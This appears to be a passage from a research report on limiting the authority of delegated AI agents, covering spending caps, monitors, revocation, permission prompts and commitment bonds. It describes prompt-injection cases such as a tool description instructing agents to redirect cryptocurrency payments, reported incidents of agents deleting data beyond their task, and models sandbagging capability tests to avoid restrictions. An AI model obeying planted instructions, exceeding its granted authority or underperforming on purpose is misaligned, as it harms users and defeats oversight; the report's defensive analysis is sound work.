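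A purchase may also have no fixed price. If B rents a server for $2 an hour at 11:50 p.m., the purchase is within both the spending limit and the deadline. But the server will use up the $500 after 250 hours and keep running unless somebody turns it off. The credential can't prevent this unless the check also covers the length of the rental, or the provider cuts off the server when the money runs out.

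Software usually cannot check the purpose of a purchase. B could rent a server to run A's calculations or to mine cryptocurrency for B's operator, and the two purchases would look identical until B ran something on the server. A can instead set limits that software can check, such as a list of approved providers, a type of server and a maximum rental period. These rule out many wrong purchases, but a purchase can satisfy all of them and still serve the wrong purpose.

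The amount becomes harder to check when B divides the work. Suppose B gives a copy of the credential to each of two helpers, C and D, and each helper keeps its own running total. If each spends $500, both checks work correctly, but A is billed $1,000. Attenuation doesn't prevent this, since neither helper has more authority than B.

B could instead give each helper $250, which keeps the total within the limit without the helpers communicating. But if C needs $300 and D needs $100, C's purchase fails even though the two purchases total only $400. To use the whole $500 safely, the helpers need shared state, a single record of the remaining money that both must check before buying.

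Zhou and Zhang explain how such a record has to work. When C asks to reserve $300, the software lowers the recorded balance from $500 to $200. When D then asks for $300, the software refuses. It must check the balance and subtract the reservation in one indivisible step. Otherwise, it could check both requests against the $500 balance before subtracting either one.

Retries can also break the limit. Suppose C sends an order, the connection drops, and C doesn't know whether the order went through. Ordinary software gives each order a unique number, so the seller can recognise a repeat and ignore it. But an agent may make a new plan, such as splitting the order in two or trying another tool, and the seller can't match the new orders to the old number. Zhou and Zhang recommend leaving the money reserved until someone has found out what happened to the first order.

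### Rules that no monitor can enforce

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes in general what checks like these can do. Schneider considered a monitor that watches a program run, step by step, and stops it just before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor can enforce a rule only if each run can be judged without comparing it with other runs, and any run that breaks the rule does so at a definite point, after which nothing can put it right. Computer scientists call these rules safety properties.

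"Never spend more than $500" is a safety property, because a purchase that takes the total to $501 breaks it whatever happens next. "Deliver the report eventually" is not a safety property, because an agent that hasn't delivered the report may still do so. Adding a deadline fixes when the second rule is broken, but a monitor that can only stop the agent still can't enforce it, because stopping the agent doesn't produce a report.

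A monitor cannot enforce rules about intent because it observes only actions. If one agent deletes a file by mistake and another uses the same command to delete the same file as sabotage, the monitor cannot distinguish the two runs, so it must allow both or stop both.

Honesty is only slightly easier to enforce. If an agent reports that its code passed every test, a monitor that recorded the tests can compare the report with the record. But if the agent reports that a supplier is reliable, nothing in the run shows whether that is true. Quality of work is similar. Software can check that a summary of a contract is under 500 words, but a summary that leaves out the most important clause may break no rule at any step. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that writing a requirement into a set of rules does not protect anyone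 if the system can't reliably observe or enforce it. Shajari puts many social and ethical requirements in this group.

A monitor also cannot fully enforce secrecy. Whether a message leaks a secret depends on whether the agent would have sent a different message had the secret been different, and checking this means comparing two runs. A monitor can enforce a cruder rule, such as "send nothing outside the company after opening the salary file". This prevents leaks by that route, but it also blocks harmless messages, such as one confirming a lunch booking. Some of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey label sensitive data and track the labels as the agent works, so they need to block only messages that could depend on the file.

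Schneider's result applies to monitors that can only stop a program. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker have since shown that a monitor able to hold back actions and release them later can enforce some further rules, such as holding a delivery until the payment arrives. Sending an action to a person for approval also goes beyond Schneider's monitor, since the person can consider information the software doesn't have. The next section covers how well people do this.

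### Withdrawing authority during a task

A principal may want to take authority back while the agent is still working. Yue tried to do this by sending messages, which the agent could ignore. Revoking the agent's access to the mail account would probably have stopped it at the next deletion, because the mail service would have refused the call.

Revocation only works if the enforcement point checks that the authority is still valid before each action. Many systems check only when a session begins. Bucci and colleagues note that even with a check before every action, there is an unavoidable race between the revocation and any request already on its way. Short expiry times limit the damage, since a token that lasts five minutes can't be misused for long.

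Queues add another delay. In an example from Shajari, a system approves an agent's trade and places it in a queue. Before the trade reaches the market, new evidence leads the system to reduce the agent's trading limit. If the program that empties the queue treats everything in it as approved, the trade goes through under authority the agent no longer has. Shajari proposes numbering each version of the agent's authority, so that the final enforcement point rejects the trade because it was approved under version 41 and the current version is 42.

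Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request already sent to another company. That company has to cooperate to cancel it. Information that has already reached its recipient cannot be recalled.

Authority can also outlast its purpose. If B finds suitable computing for $90, the job is done, but the credential still allows another $410 of spending until it expires. Bucci and colleagues call the use of such leftover authority "ghost execution". Such spending passes every check because no enforcement point tracks whether the job is finished.

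### When another organisation runs the check

The discussion so far assumes that the enforcement point applies the rules the principal intended. When A hires an agent from another organisation, someone else runs the enforcement point, so A can no longer be sure of this.

Authenticated delegation is meant to give that enforcement point better information. In the best-known proposal, Tobin South and colleagues extend two standards that websites already use: OAuth 2.0, which lets a user give an app limited access to an account, and OpenID Connect, which confirms who the user is. One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third records the user's authorisation of that agent within stated limits. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) recommends this kind of precise, auditable permission for agents that exchange tasks through A2A.

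A cloud provider can use such tokens to verify that a real customer authorised B to spend up to $500, but must still enforce the limit itself. According to Zhou and Zhang, MCP and A2A standardise how the parties identify themselves and some broad categories of permission, but leave finer limits to other mechanisms. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviewed the evidence up to August 2026 and concluded that the two protocols help systems work together but do not establish trustworthy delegation.

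Limits can also disappear when permissions are translated between systems. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The agent's own system records this correctly, but then requests a token from the mail service, which offers only a general permission to send mail. The mail service finds the token valid and would deliver any message to any recipient. The restrictions to Alice and to the summary are lost, even though each part worked as designed. To preserve them, the final system must allow only actions that the original policy allows.

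Bucci and colleagues describe a real deployment in which the authorisation and the request had separate signatures. An attacker took a valid authorisation and attached a different request to it. The solution was a single signature covering both.

A's most dependable limits are therefore those on its own side of the transaction. For example, a cap on A's payment account would limit C and D to a combined $500 even if B's enforcement point did nothing.

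### What tests have found

The strongest published results are for defences against planted instructions. Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data. Progent reduced the attacks' success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

Most of these tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models resist such attacks better even without an added defence. Against Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of the attacks succeeded with no defence and 0.5% with Progent, so the check still stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

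In Progent, a language model writes the rules for each task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Separate software compares the old and new rules, and a change takes effect automatically only if the new rules allow no call that the old ones blocked. Any other change needs approval. In the main experiments, the researchers approved all such changes automatically to imitate a careless user. The approval requirement therefore blocked nothing in those runs, and the low attack success rates are mainly evidence that the language model wrote good rules. When a careful person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell to zero.

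*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) instead enforces limits on each MCP server, the program that provides an agent with tools. It runs the server inside a sealed container, and a manifest lists the files, network addresses and other resources the server may use. AgentBound stopped a malicious maps server from contacting an attacker's address because that address was not on the list. It did not stop a server for telling the time whose description included instructions for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments. The payment tool was allowed to make payments, and only the recipient had changed. A check that ignores the values in a call cannot detect that change, so the confused deputy problem remains here too.

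These systems add little delay. AgentBound adds a few hundred milliseconds when a server starts and less than a millisecond to each operation afterwards. MiniScope makes tasks 1–6% slower, not counting the time a user takes to answer its prompts.

The cost in legitimate work is harder to establish. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* observes that the field has no agreed way to evaluate least privilege, and recommends counting wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. By that standard, the evidence is thin:

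- Shi and colleagues report that agents with Progent completed about as many tasks as before, with a marginal drop for some models. Only 6% of the rule changes in AgentDojo needed approval.
- Mellafe Zuvic found that ScopeGate wrongly refused none of ten legitimate calls. Ten is too few to rule out a substantial rate of wrongful refusals.
- Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use and found that MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the type of user. They did not measure how many legitimate tasks it blocked.
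- Bühler and colleagues report that 80.9% of their automatically written manifests were correct, but this rests on about 21 developers who gave a verdict, out of 96 they contacted.

In a second check, Bühler and colleagues wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers and compared them with the automatic ones. The two versions were identical for 28 servers. The other 20 had 29 differences in total, and 23 of these were permissions that the automatic manifests had left out. If the handwritten versions were right, enforcing the automatic ones would have stopped some servers from doing part of their normal work.

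The main results of these tests concern attackers, and none of the tests isolates accidental overreach, in which an agent exceeds its authority unprompted. An attacker usually wants something far outside the task, such as a payment to a stranger, which narrow rules easily exclude. Accidental overreach tends to be closer to the task, which makes it harder to exclude. In the folder clean-up from the work on overeager coding agents, a rule that allowed the agent to delete files in that folder would also have allowed it to delete the only copy of the passwords. Progent's rules for AgentDojo let agents freely use reading tools that look harmless, so they would not stop an agent from reading something it had no permission to read.

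The known incidents suggest that action limits would prevent some accidents very reliably and others hardly at all. A token restricted to web domains could not have deleted PocketOS's data, and a mail connection without a delete function could not have emptied Yue's inbox. But no simple rule would have stopped the AI agent that was supposed to send a booking agent some performance dates and added the venue and ticket tier. It had permission to message the booking agent, but it included details it should have left out.

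AuthorizationBench would be a good place to measure the difference. Researchers could add an enforcement point and have someone write its rules from the instruction alone, without seeing the list of forbidden actions. They could then count the remaining cases of overreach and the jobs that no longer got done.

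## Who sets the limits, and how tightly

Someone has to choose an action limit before software can enforce it. If the limit is too narrow, the agent can't finish the job or keeps stopping to ask for permission. If it is too wide, the agent has authority it doesn't need, which it may use by mistake or on an attacker's instructions.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) illustrates the trade-off with a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers keep code in repositories. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. But a common type of access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and lets it use them in every repository its user can access. In 2025 the security company Invariant Labs reported that an instruction planted in a public repository could lead an agent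 to publish its user's private repositories. A token for reading a single repository would have prevented this. But it would not let the assistant fix a failing build, which requires writing code, or work in another repository, and the user might need either of these next.

Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent start with very little authority and borrow more for short periods, up to a maximum its owner has set. Each loan would use up part of a budget, and more powerful permissions would use up more. The researchers have not yet tested whether agents would respond sensibly to these deductions.

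In practice, people tend to grant too much authority. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, 99.8% of which had more permissions than they needed. Agents don't reliably make up for this by choosing less powerful tools. *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, a benchmark from 2026, tested 11 agents on tasks that a less powerful tool could complete. Parkinson and colleagues report that 6 of them chose a more powerful tool in over 30% of cases.

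*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Only a quarter named explicit permissions as one of their two main controls on AI, making it the least common choice. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio explains that it is hard to say what a new agent will need, so organisations plan to tighten its limits once they understand it better, but they rarely do.

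It isn't always clear who should set an agent's limits. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, distinguish limits that a product's maker sets for everyone from limits that each user sets. The platform where an agent acts may also want to set limits, for example when a shopping site bans agents that its customers have authorised. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, argue that a platform veto helps prevent fraud and overload but discourages investment in useful agents, since the platform can shut them out later. If users decide alone, an agent's maker has too little reason to prevent harm to others. Zhang and Xu favour certification, under which a platform could not refuse an agent that met set standards for security, auditing and revocation. They support this with simulations that use illustrative parameter values, so the results don't show how certification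 would work on a real platform.

### Three designs for the same day

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how well users can set limits. In August 2026, 113 Americans who did not work in software each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven went beyond them: calling the airport, buying travel insurance, buying a lounge pass, deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions, reading private messages, and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

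In one group, participants approved or refused every action. In the second, an automated reviewer (a language model) allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. In the third, participants wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

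| Design | People | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Overreach prompts approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| Automated review | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| Standing rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the 20.1-point difference remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Standing rules also saved little time. People spent an average of 129 seconds on them, including writing them, compared with 142 seconds approving each action.

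The rules did poorly mainly because most of them left the decision to a prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 people in this group faced 245 overreach actions. The "never" rules blocked 31 of them and the "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 went to a prompt, where people approved 133, which was most of the 148 overreach actions that went through. Had these participants approved prompts at the first group's rate of 40.3%, standing rules would have blocked about 61% of overreach, slightly more than per-action approval did.

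Yan's data can't show why they approved so many. Even if the most cautious people chose "never" and so saw fewer prompts, that wouldn't explain why more overreach went through in the group as a whole. Perhaps writing rules made people feel protected, so they took a prompt as a sign that the action had already passed a check. Participants did report feeling in control under all three designs.

The automated reviewer referred all seven overreaching actions to the participant rather than blocking any itself, so people made the final decision on each one in the first two groups. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a model would do if it made the final decisions.

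It is also debatable whether an action is still overreach once the principal approves it, since approval extends the agent's authority. Yan counts these actions because the original tasks did not include them. Some were probably welcome, and all 31 people in the standing-rules group who saw a prompt about calling the airport approved it. Other approvals look more like lapses. People approved 24 of the 56 prompts about a kind of action that they themselves had said beforehand the assistant should never take.

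A simulated day is a fair way to compare designs because everyone sees the same actions with the same descriptions, but it is a poor guide to how often people would approve overreach in real life. Participants did not pay for the $12 insurance and the private messages were not theirs, so they may have been more relaxed than usual. On the other hand, sessions averaged about 11 minutes and supervising was the whole task, so they may have paid more attention than someone who has used an assistant for months.

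The experiment also can't show that writing one's own rules is a bad idea in general. The categories were very broad. "Spend money" covered both the airport ride the user requested and the lounge pass nobody asked for, so "ask" was a reasonable choice. Yan also recruited 19 of the 35 people in the standing-rules group later, without random assignment. The gap was slightly larger in the original random sample, at 25.0 points, but that sample had only 16 people with standing rules.

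### Approval fatigue

People who see many prompts tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates alone don't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do object when they review the work as a whole.

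Anthropic also ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to justify making that reviewer the default, and the testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own code. The fall within sessions is still good evidence of fatigue, but fatigue can't be the whole problem, since most people missed the command even at the start. Yan's first group refused about 60% of overreach, perhaps because they read plain descriptions such as "Read your private messages", while Anthropic's testers had to interpret a command.

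Programmers describe similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, fewer than half said they read requests carefully, about a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved them by default. The researchers warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a settled preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

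Fatigue also leads people to write rules that are far too broad. In June 2026, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, such as allowing any Python program. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval.

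More informative approval prompts help people reject unsafe requests, but decisions take longer. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look harmless on their own. For example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The agent built the file from raw invoices, but the prompt doesn't show this. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55.0% of unsafe requests. When the prompt also showed the user's original instruction and the consequences of the action, they approved 24.2%. Approval of legitimate requests fell only from 91.7% to 85.8%, but the median decision time rose from 16 seconds to 33. People may not spend that long on each prompt if they get hundreds a day.

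Letting a model decide avoids fatigue but creates other errors. In Anthropic's March tests, its reviewer wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but missed 17% of 52 real cases where Claude went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) cites an outside test in which the reviewer missed up to 81% of the actions it should have blocked, though Yan notes that this test used deliberately ambiguous requests.

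### From plain language to rules for tools

Enforcing a rule such as "never delete anything" also requires software that can tell which tools delete things. Yan built a classifier for this, using Claude Sonnet 5 to read each tool's name, description and input format and label its possible consequences. On 100 tools it had not seen before, the classifier's action labels exactly matched those of human annotators for 69.0%, and it got the main action right for 90.0%.

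Suppose a tool sends a file and then deletes the original. If the classifier labels it only "send", it has the main action right, but a rule against deletion won't stop the tool. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action, the classifier missed 14% of the tools the rule should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%.

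Yan deliberately chose many difficult tools, so an ordinary collection might produce fewer errors. But the classifier was also inconsistent: when it labelled ten of the difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels across runs. It also labels each tool in general, regardless of what the agent is using it for, so it can't distinguish the airport ride from the lounge pass if the same tool buys both. None of these errors affected the experiment with participants, because Yan had fixed the labels in advance, but they would be an additional weakness in a real product.

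Organisations have the same difficulty with their written policies. In an example from *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), a sentence that lets someone see a patient's medical identifier becomes a rule giving access to the whole record. The rule is well formed, so a check for contradictions or duplicates won't find the mistake. When the developers of an earlier system, Text2NGAC, planted such errors in correct policies, their five automatic tests caught only 9.2%. Models also make mistakes when asked to choose the permissions directly. Tu and Tu report that in AuthBench, a test of this ability, leading models both withheld access that a task needed and granted access that it didn't need.

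### Why a simple cap often works best

Spending limits are easier to write, but someone still has to choose the amount. Economists have studied this choice since Bengt Holmström's work in the 1970s. They treat it as a problem where the agent knows more than the principal but has slightly different goals.

Suppose agent A needs between $0 and $1,000 of computing, with every amount equally likely. Agent B can work out the right amount, but A can't. B's operator earns a commission, so B always wants to spend $250 more than A needs. A's loss is the square of the error, whether the spending is too high or too low, so large errors count for much more than small ones.

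If A lets B choose freely, the error is always $250. If A ignores B and buys $500 of computing every time, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is $289. If A lets B choose any amount up to $750, the typical error is $204. The cap works better because A benefits from B's knowledge on small jobs while limiting overspending on large ones.

The best cap follows from a short calculation. Let 1 stand for the maximum need of $1,000, b for B's bias and k for the cap. The cap changes B's choice only when the true need is between k − b and 1, and in all those cases B spends exactly k. A does best if k equals the average need in those cases:

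k = ((k − b) + 1) / 2, so k = 1 − b

With a bias of 0.25, the cap is 0.75, or $750. The cap falls as the agent's bias increases. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) shows that once the bias reaches 0.5, A should ignore B and buy $500 of computing.

This cap is sometimes too low for both sides. If the job needs $900, A and B would both like to spend more than $750. But A can't make an exception for expensive jobs, because B would then claim that cheaper jobs were expensive too. A more elaborate rule doesn't help. If A asks B what the job needs and promises a budget for each possible answer, B will give whichever answer brings the budget closest to what it wants, so the rule amounts to a list of budgets for B to choose from. Since B tends to spend too much, A can gain only by limiting the largest choices, and a single ceiling is the best way to do that.

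The best limits depend on what A knows. If A knows only the largest bias B might have, *Delegation without Priors* (2026) recommends setting the limits for that bias. If A doesn't know which needs are more likely and wants the best worst-case guarantee, *Random Cap* (2026) recommends drawing the cap at random, because no fixed cap gives as good a guarantee. Even when A knows the likelihoods, the best rule is not always a cap.

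The theory also requires a scale on which an agent can go too far, such as money, time or the number of files it may delete. It is little help in deciding whether an agent should read private messages at all.

### When an agent gains by looking less capable

A principal may want to test an agent before choosing its cap. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) analyses what happens when the agent knows that its score will affect its permissions. In the paper's model, an agent's capability c is the largest action it can take, which here could be the largest order B can handle. B can fail a test on purpose (sandbagging), but it can't pass one beyond its ability.

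If A knew B's capability c and how an agent's bias b(c) varies with capability, the best cap would be the smaller of c and 1 − b(c). When A has to rely on test scores, B has no reason to sandbag as long as a higher score never lowers the cap. Whether the best caps meet this condition depends on how bias changes with capability.

Bergemann and colleagues give an example in which more capable agents are more biased, with an agent of capability c having bias b(c) = 0.4c − 0.1. On the $1,000 scale, an agent that can handle orders of up to $1,000 has a bias of $300, so its cap should be $700. An agent that can handle only $786 has a bias of about $214, and its cap should be $786. The stronger agent can raise its cap by $86 by deliberately failing the tests for orders above $786. A's best response is to ignore the scores and give every agent the same cap, which is about $749 if capabilities are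 spread evenly between $500 and $1,000.

In another example, bias falls as capability rises, with b(c) = 0.5 − 0.4c. The agent that can handle $1,000 now has a bias of only $100 and a cap of $900, the highest of any agent. It therefore has no reason to hide its capability, and A does as well as if it had known the agent's capability from the start. If agents of medium capability are the most biased, A should give a range of them the same cap and allow more only to agents whose scores prove they are above that range.

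Nobody knows which of these patterns real AI systems follow. The model also assumes that the agent has stable aims and can foresee how its score will affect its permissions. There is some evidence of such foresight. Bergemann and colleagues cite tests in which models deliberately underperformed after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions or removal of the tested ability.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all require stronger safeguards before they release more capable models. If those safeguards restrict what a model may do, a model trying to gain more freedom has an incentive to score badly on capability tests. A principal who suspects that more capable agents are also more biased would do better to cap the agent's actions without using its test score.

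## Declared commitments and what makes them binding

Agent A can cap spending from its own payment account, but it can't install a rule on agent B's computers. It can instead ask B for a commitment, which is a declaration of how B will behave. The commitment binds B only if B or its operator would lose something by breaking it.

Other statements about the same $500 are easy to confuse with a commitment. If B reports that the job will probably cost $400, it has made a prediction. *A static Theory of Promises* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2008) separates predictions from promises by the speaker's part in the outcome. B keeps a promise through its own conduct, whereas a prediction can come true without B doing anything. If A tells B to spend at most $500, that is an instruction, and B hasn't yet agreed to anything. If B agrees to the limit and A agrees to pay a $50 fee in return, they have a contract,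 which consists of commitments by both sides and can usually be enforced in court. An action limit blocks any purchase that would take the total past $500, whether or not B has declared anything.

Some statements are partly commitment and partly prediction. When B says "The computing will be ready by midnight", B commits to placing the order but only predicts what the provider will do. Bergstra and Burgess accept that a theory of promises might cover both, and give the example of a tour operator who promises good weather. To control misuse, it is better to keep them separate, since penalizing the tour operator cannot change the weather. Unlike this report, Bergstra and Burgess call the public declaration a promise and reserve "commitment" for a private decision.

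### Promise theory

Mark Burgess proposed promise theory in 2004. It grew out of CFEngine, a program for managing large numbers of computers, in which an agent on each machine kept it in line with a policy instead of waiting for commands from a central controller. Researchers had mostly described such systems in terms of obligations and commands, which Burgess thought unrealistic for machines that no outsider could fully control.

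The theory's basic rule is that an agent can promise only its own behaviour. *Program Promises* (2008) defines a promise as an autonomous statement of behaviour that nobody has yet verified. *Quantitative Promise Theory* (2026) adds that a promise is neither a guarantee nor an obligation, and may be inaccurate.

*Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) applies the theory to AI agents. A promise has no effect until the other party accepts it, and then only where the offer and the acceptance overlap. If B offers to enforce limits in dollars or pounds and A deals only in dollars, their arrangement covers only dollars. Burgess uses the term "imposition" for a demand that nobody has agreed to, and compares it to throwing a ball to someone without arranging it first.

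The basic rule makes subcontracting laborious. If B hires agent C, B can't promise that C will stay within budget, but it can promise to give C no more than $200 and to hire C only if C makes a promise of its own. For full assurance, every party has to promise its part to every other party, which takes n(n − 1) promises for n parties. Three parties need six promises, and five need 20. Burgess observes that people often give up tracking these promises and trust one another instead.

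Burgess also argues that the party relying on a promise is responsible for the outcome, because that party makes the final decision about whether to rely on it. On this view, if a provider lets A down, A can blame only its own policy, because it could have arranged a second provider. This is good engineering advice but hard to accept as an account of fault, since most people would blame B if B lied about its spending limit. Burgess does treat moral blame as a separate matter, and leaves it to social norms and the law. Promise theory therefore helps A decide how far to rely on B, but offers much less help in making B behave.

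### What B signs

Windley's sample promise is a short structured document from agent B to agent A about purchases of computing. In one sentence, B declares that it will stay within any spending limit it receives. The document then names the rule B will apply, which refuses any purchase that would take total spending over the limit. It lists the rule's six inputs: the limit's amount, currency and expiry time, the purchase's amount and currency, and the total spent so far. It also states that the check takes place on B's own system, and it ends with B's signature.

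The list of inputs is the most useful part. A could use it to notice that its credential is missing the currency. The list also makes the promise specific enough to be proved false. For example, an agent that keeps no running total cannot supply the sixth input, so its promise would be false.

The signature proves that someone with B's key signed this exact text, but not that the named rule exists, does what its name suggests, or is applied to B's purchases. B's operator could attach the name to a program that approves everything, or switch off a genuine rule the next day. The sample has no version number or end date, so A can't tell from it how long the promise holds. The signature is mainly useful after a breach, when B's operator can't plausibly deny that B made the promise.

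A can look for better evidence in advance. It could set a $500 limit and have B attempt a $501 purchase, though a refusal would show only that the rule worked once. An independent auditor could inspect B's system. Some processors can sign a record of the program they are running, which would show that the rule was present but not that every purchase had to be checked against it.

The sample also leaves gaps in what B promises. The credential restricts the purpose of the purchase, but the promise doesn't mention purpose. Windley describes the document as covering audit signals, the records A would use to check B's conduct, but the sample has no field for them. It also doesn't specify what B loses by breaking the promise.

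### When free declarations help

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making or breaking it. Windley's sample promise is cheap talk unless A can penalize a breach, such as by taking its business elsewhere. Cheap talk can still be useful when both sides want the same thing.

Suppose C and D have 1,000 files to sort and want to avoid doing the same ones. C announces that it will take the first 500. If D believes this and takes the rest, C has no reason to do anything else, so the promise needs no enforcement. B's declaration that it reads all times as universal time also needs no enforcement, because B gains nothing by misleading anyone. The declaration lets a principal in Denver see that "midnight" will arrive in the late afternoon, so the principal can change the credential.

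Declarations reduce accidents mainly by exposing misunderstandings that neither side wants. They do little to prevent other kinds of accident. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data had apparently misjudged what its command would affect, and a sincere promise to leave the live database alone would not have corrected that mistake.

Declarations lose their value when interests conflict. If B's operator earns a commission on every dollar spent, B has reason to promise restraint whether or not it will show any, so A can't use the promise to tell an honest agent from a dishonest one.

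Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed a middle ground in 1982. Their model concerns reports of facts, but it shows how much a slightly biased party can credibly communicate. Suppose, as before, that A needs between $0 and $1,000 of computing, with every amount equally likely, and that only B knows the amount. This time A makes the purchase and B only advises. B would like A to spend $100 more than it needs.

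If A believed exact figures, B would add $100 to each one. A would learn to subtract $100, B would add more, and the figures would soon mean nothing. But A can believe B if B reports only whether the need is below or above $300. A then spends the midpoint of the reported range, either $150 or $650. When the need is exactly $300, B wants A to spend $400, which is halfway between those amounts. B prefers $150 when the need is lower and $650 when it is higher, so B does best by telling the truth.

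With a bias of $250 or more, even this two-way report fails, and A should ignore anything B reports for free.

### How large a bond must be

A bond can make a promise credible when interests conflict. B's operator puts up money in advance and loses it if B turns out to have broken the promise. Let g be the operator's gain from a breach, p the chance that someone detects and proves it, and F the size of the bond. On average, a breach earns the operator

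g − pF

A breach doesn't pay if the bond is at least g / p, where g is the operator's gain from the breach and p is the probability that A proves it. If the operator can gain $500 and A proves one breach in four, the bond must be at least $2,000.

That is a lot of money to lock up for a $50 fee. Better detection reduces the bond needed. If A could prove nine breaches in ten, $556 would be enough, so A may do better to pay for reliable receipts than to demand a larger bond. Conversely, a large bond lets A check fewer jobs. Burgess describes trust as a way to save the work of checking, and a bond can save A that work when it doesn't trust the other party. An operator that expects to lose future business after a breach can post a smaller bond, because that expected loss also deters it.

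The calculation uses the operator's gain, which may be much smaller than A's loss. If B overspends by $120 and its operator earns a 10% commission on the excess, the gain is $12 and a $48 bond is enough to deter the operator. But if B overspends anyway, the $48 won't cover A's loss.

The formula also assumes that nobody finds an honest agent in breach. If the chance of a false finding is q, an honest operator loses qF on average, so the bond must be at least g / (p − q). With q at 5%, the minimum bond rises to $2,500, and an honest operator expects to lose $125 a job. No operator would accept that for a $50 fee. If false findings are as common as true ones, no bond works, because an honest operator is as likely to lose the money as a dishonest one.

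One bond may also back many promises. If B's operator shows the same $2,000 bond to ten customers and takes $500 from each, it gains $5,000, so losing the bond won't deter it even if it is sure to be caught. A needs to know that the bond is reserved for its own job, or that it grows with the number of jobs under way.

Bonds can also reduce accidents, though less directly, by giving operators a reason to fix bugs. An agent that misreads a price isn't weighing gains against penalties and owns nothing to forfeit, but its operator has money at stake. If a bug causes overspending in one job in 100, and A proves a quarter of the cases, a $2,000 bond costs the operator an average of $5 a job, or $5,000 over 1,000 jobs.

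Escrow is a related arrangement in which a third party holds money until someone has met an agreed condition. It addresses a deadlock that Burgess describes, in which B will deliver only after payment and A will pay only after delivery, so one of them has to risk going first. With escrow, A pays the third party, B delivers, and the third party releases the money to B.

Holding B's fee in escrow puts only $50 at stake, well short of the $2,000 needed to deter a $500 theft. Escrow helps more if the third party also holds A's $500 and pays providers directly, refusing anything over the total. The third party then enforces the limit outside B's control, so A no longer depends on B's promise to stay within it. Software can do this, but only for conditions it can check, such as the total on the invoices.

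### Who decides that B broke its promise

The values of p and q depend on who judges, and in promise theory everyone judges. Bergstra and Burgess hold that whether a promise is kept depends on the observer. They consider a promise broken outright only when no reasonable observer could regard it as kept, now or later. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also leaves third parties free to assess whether a promise is kept.

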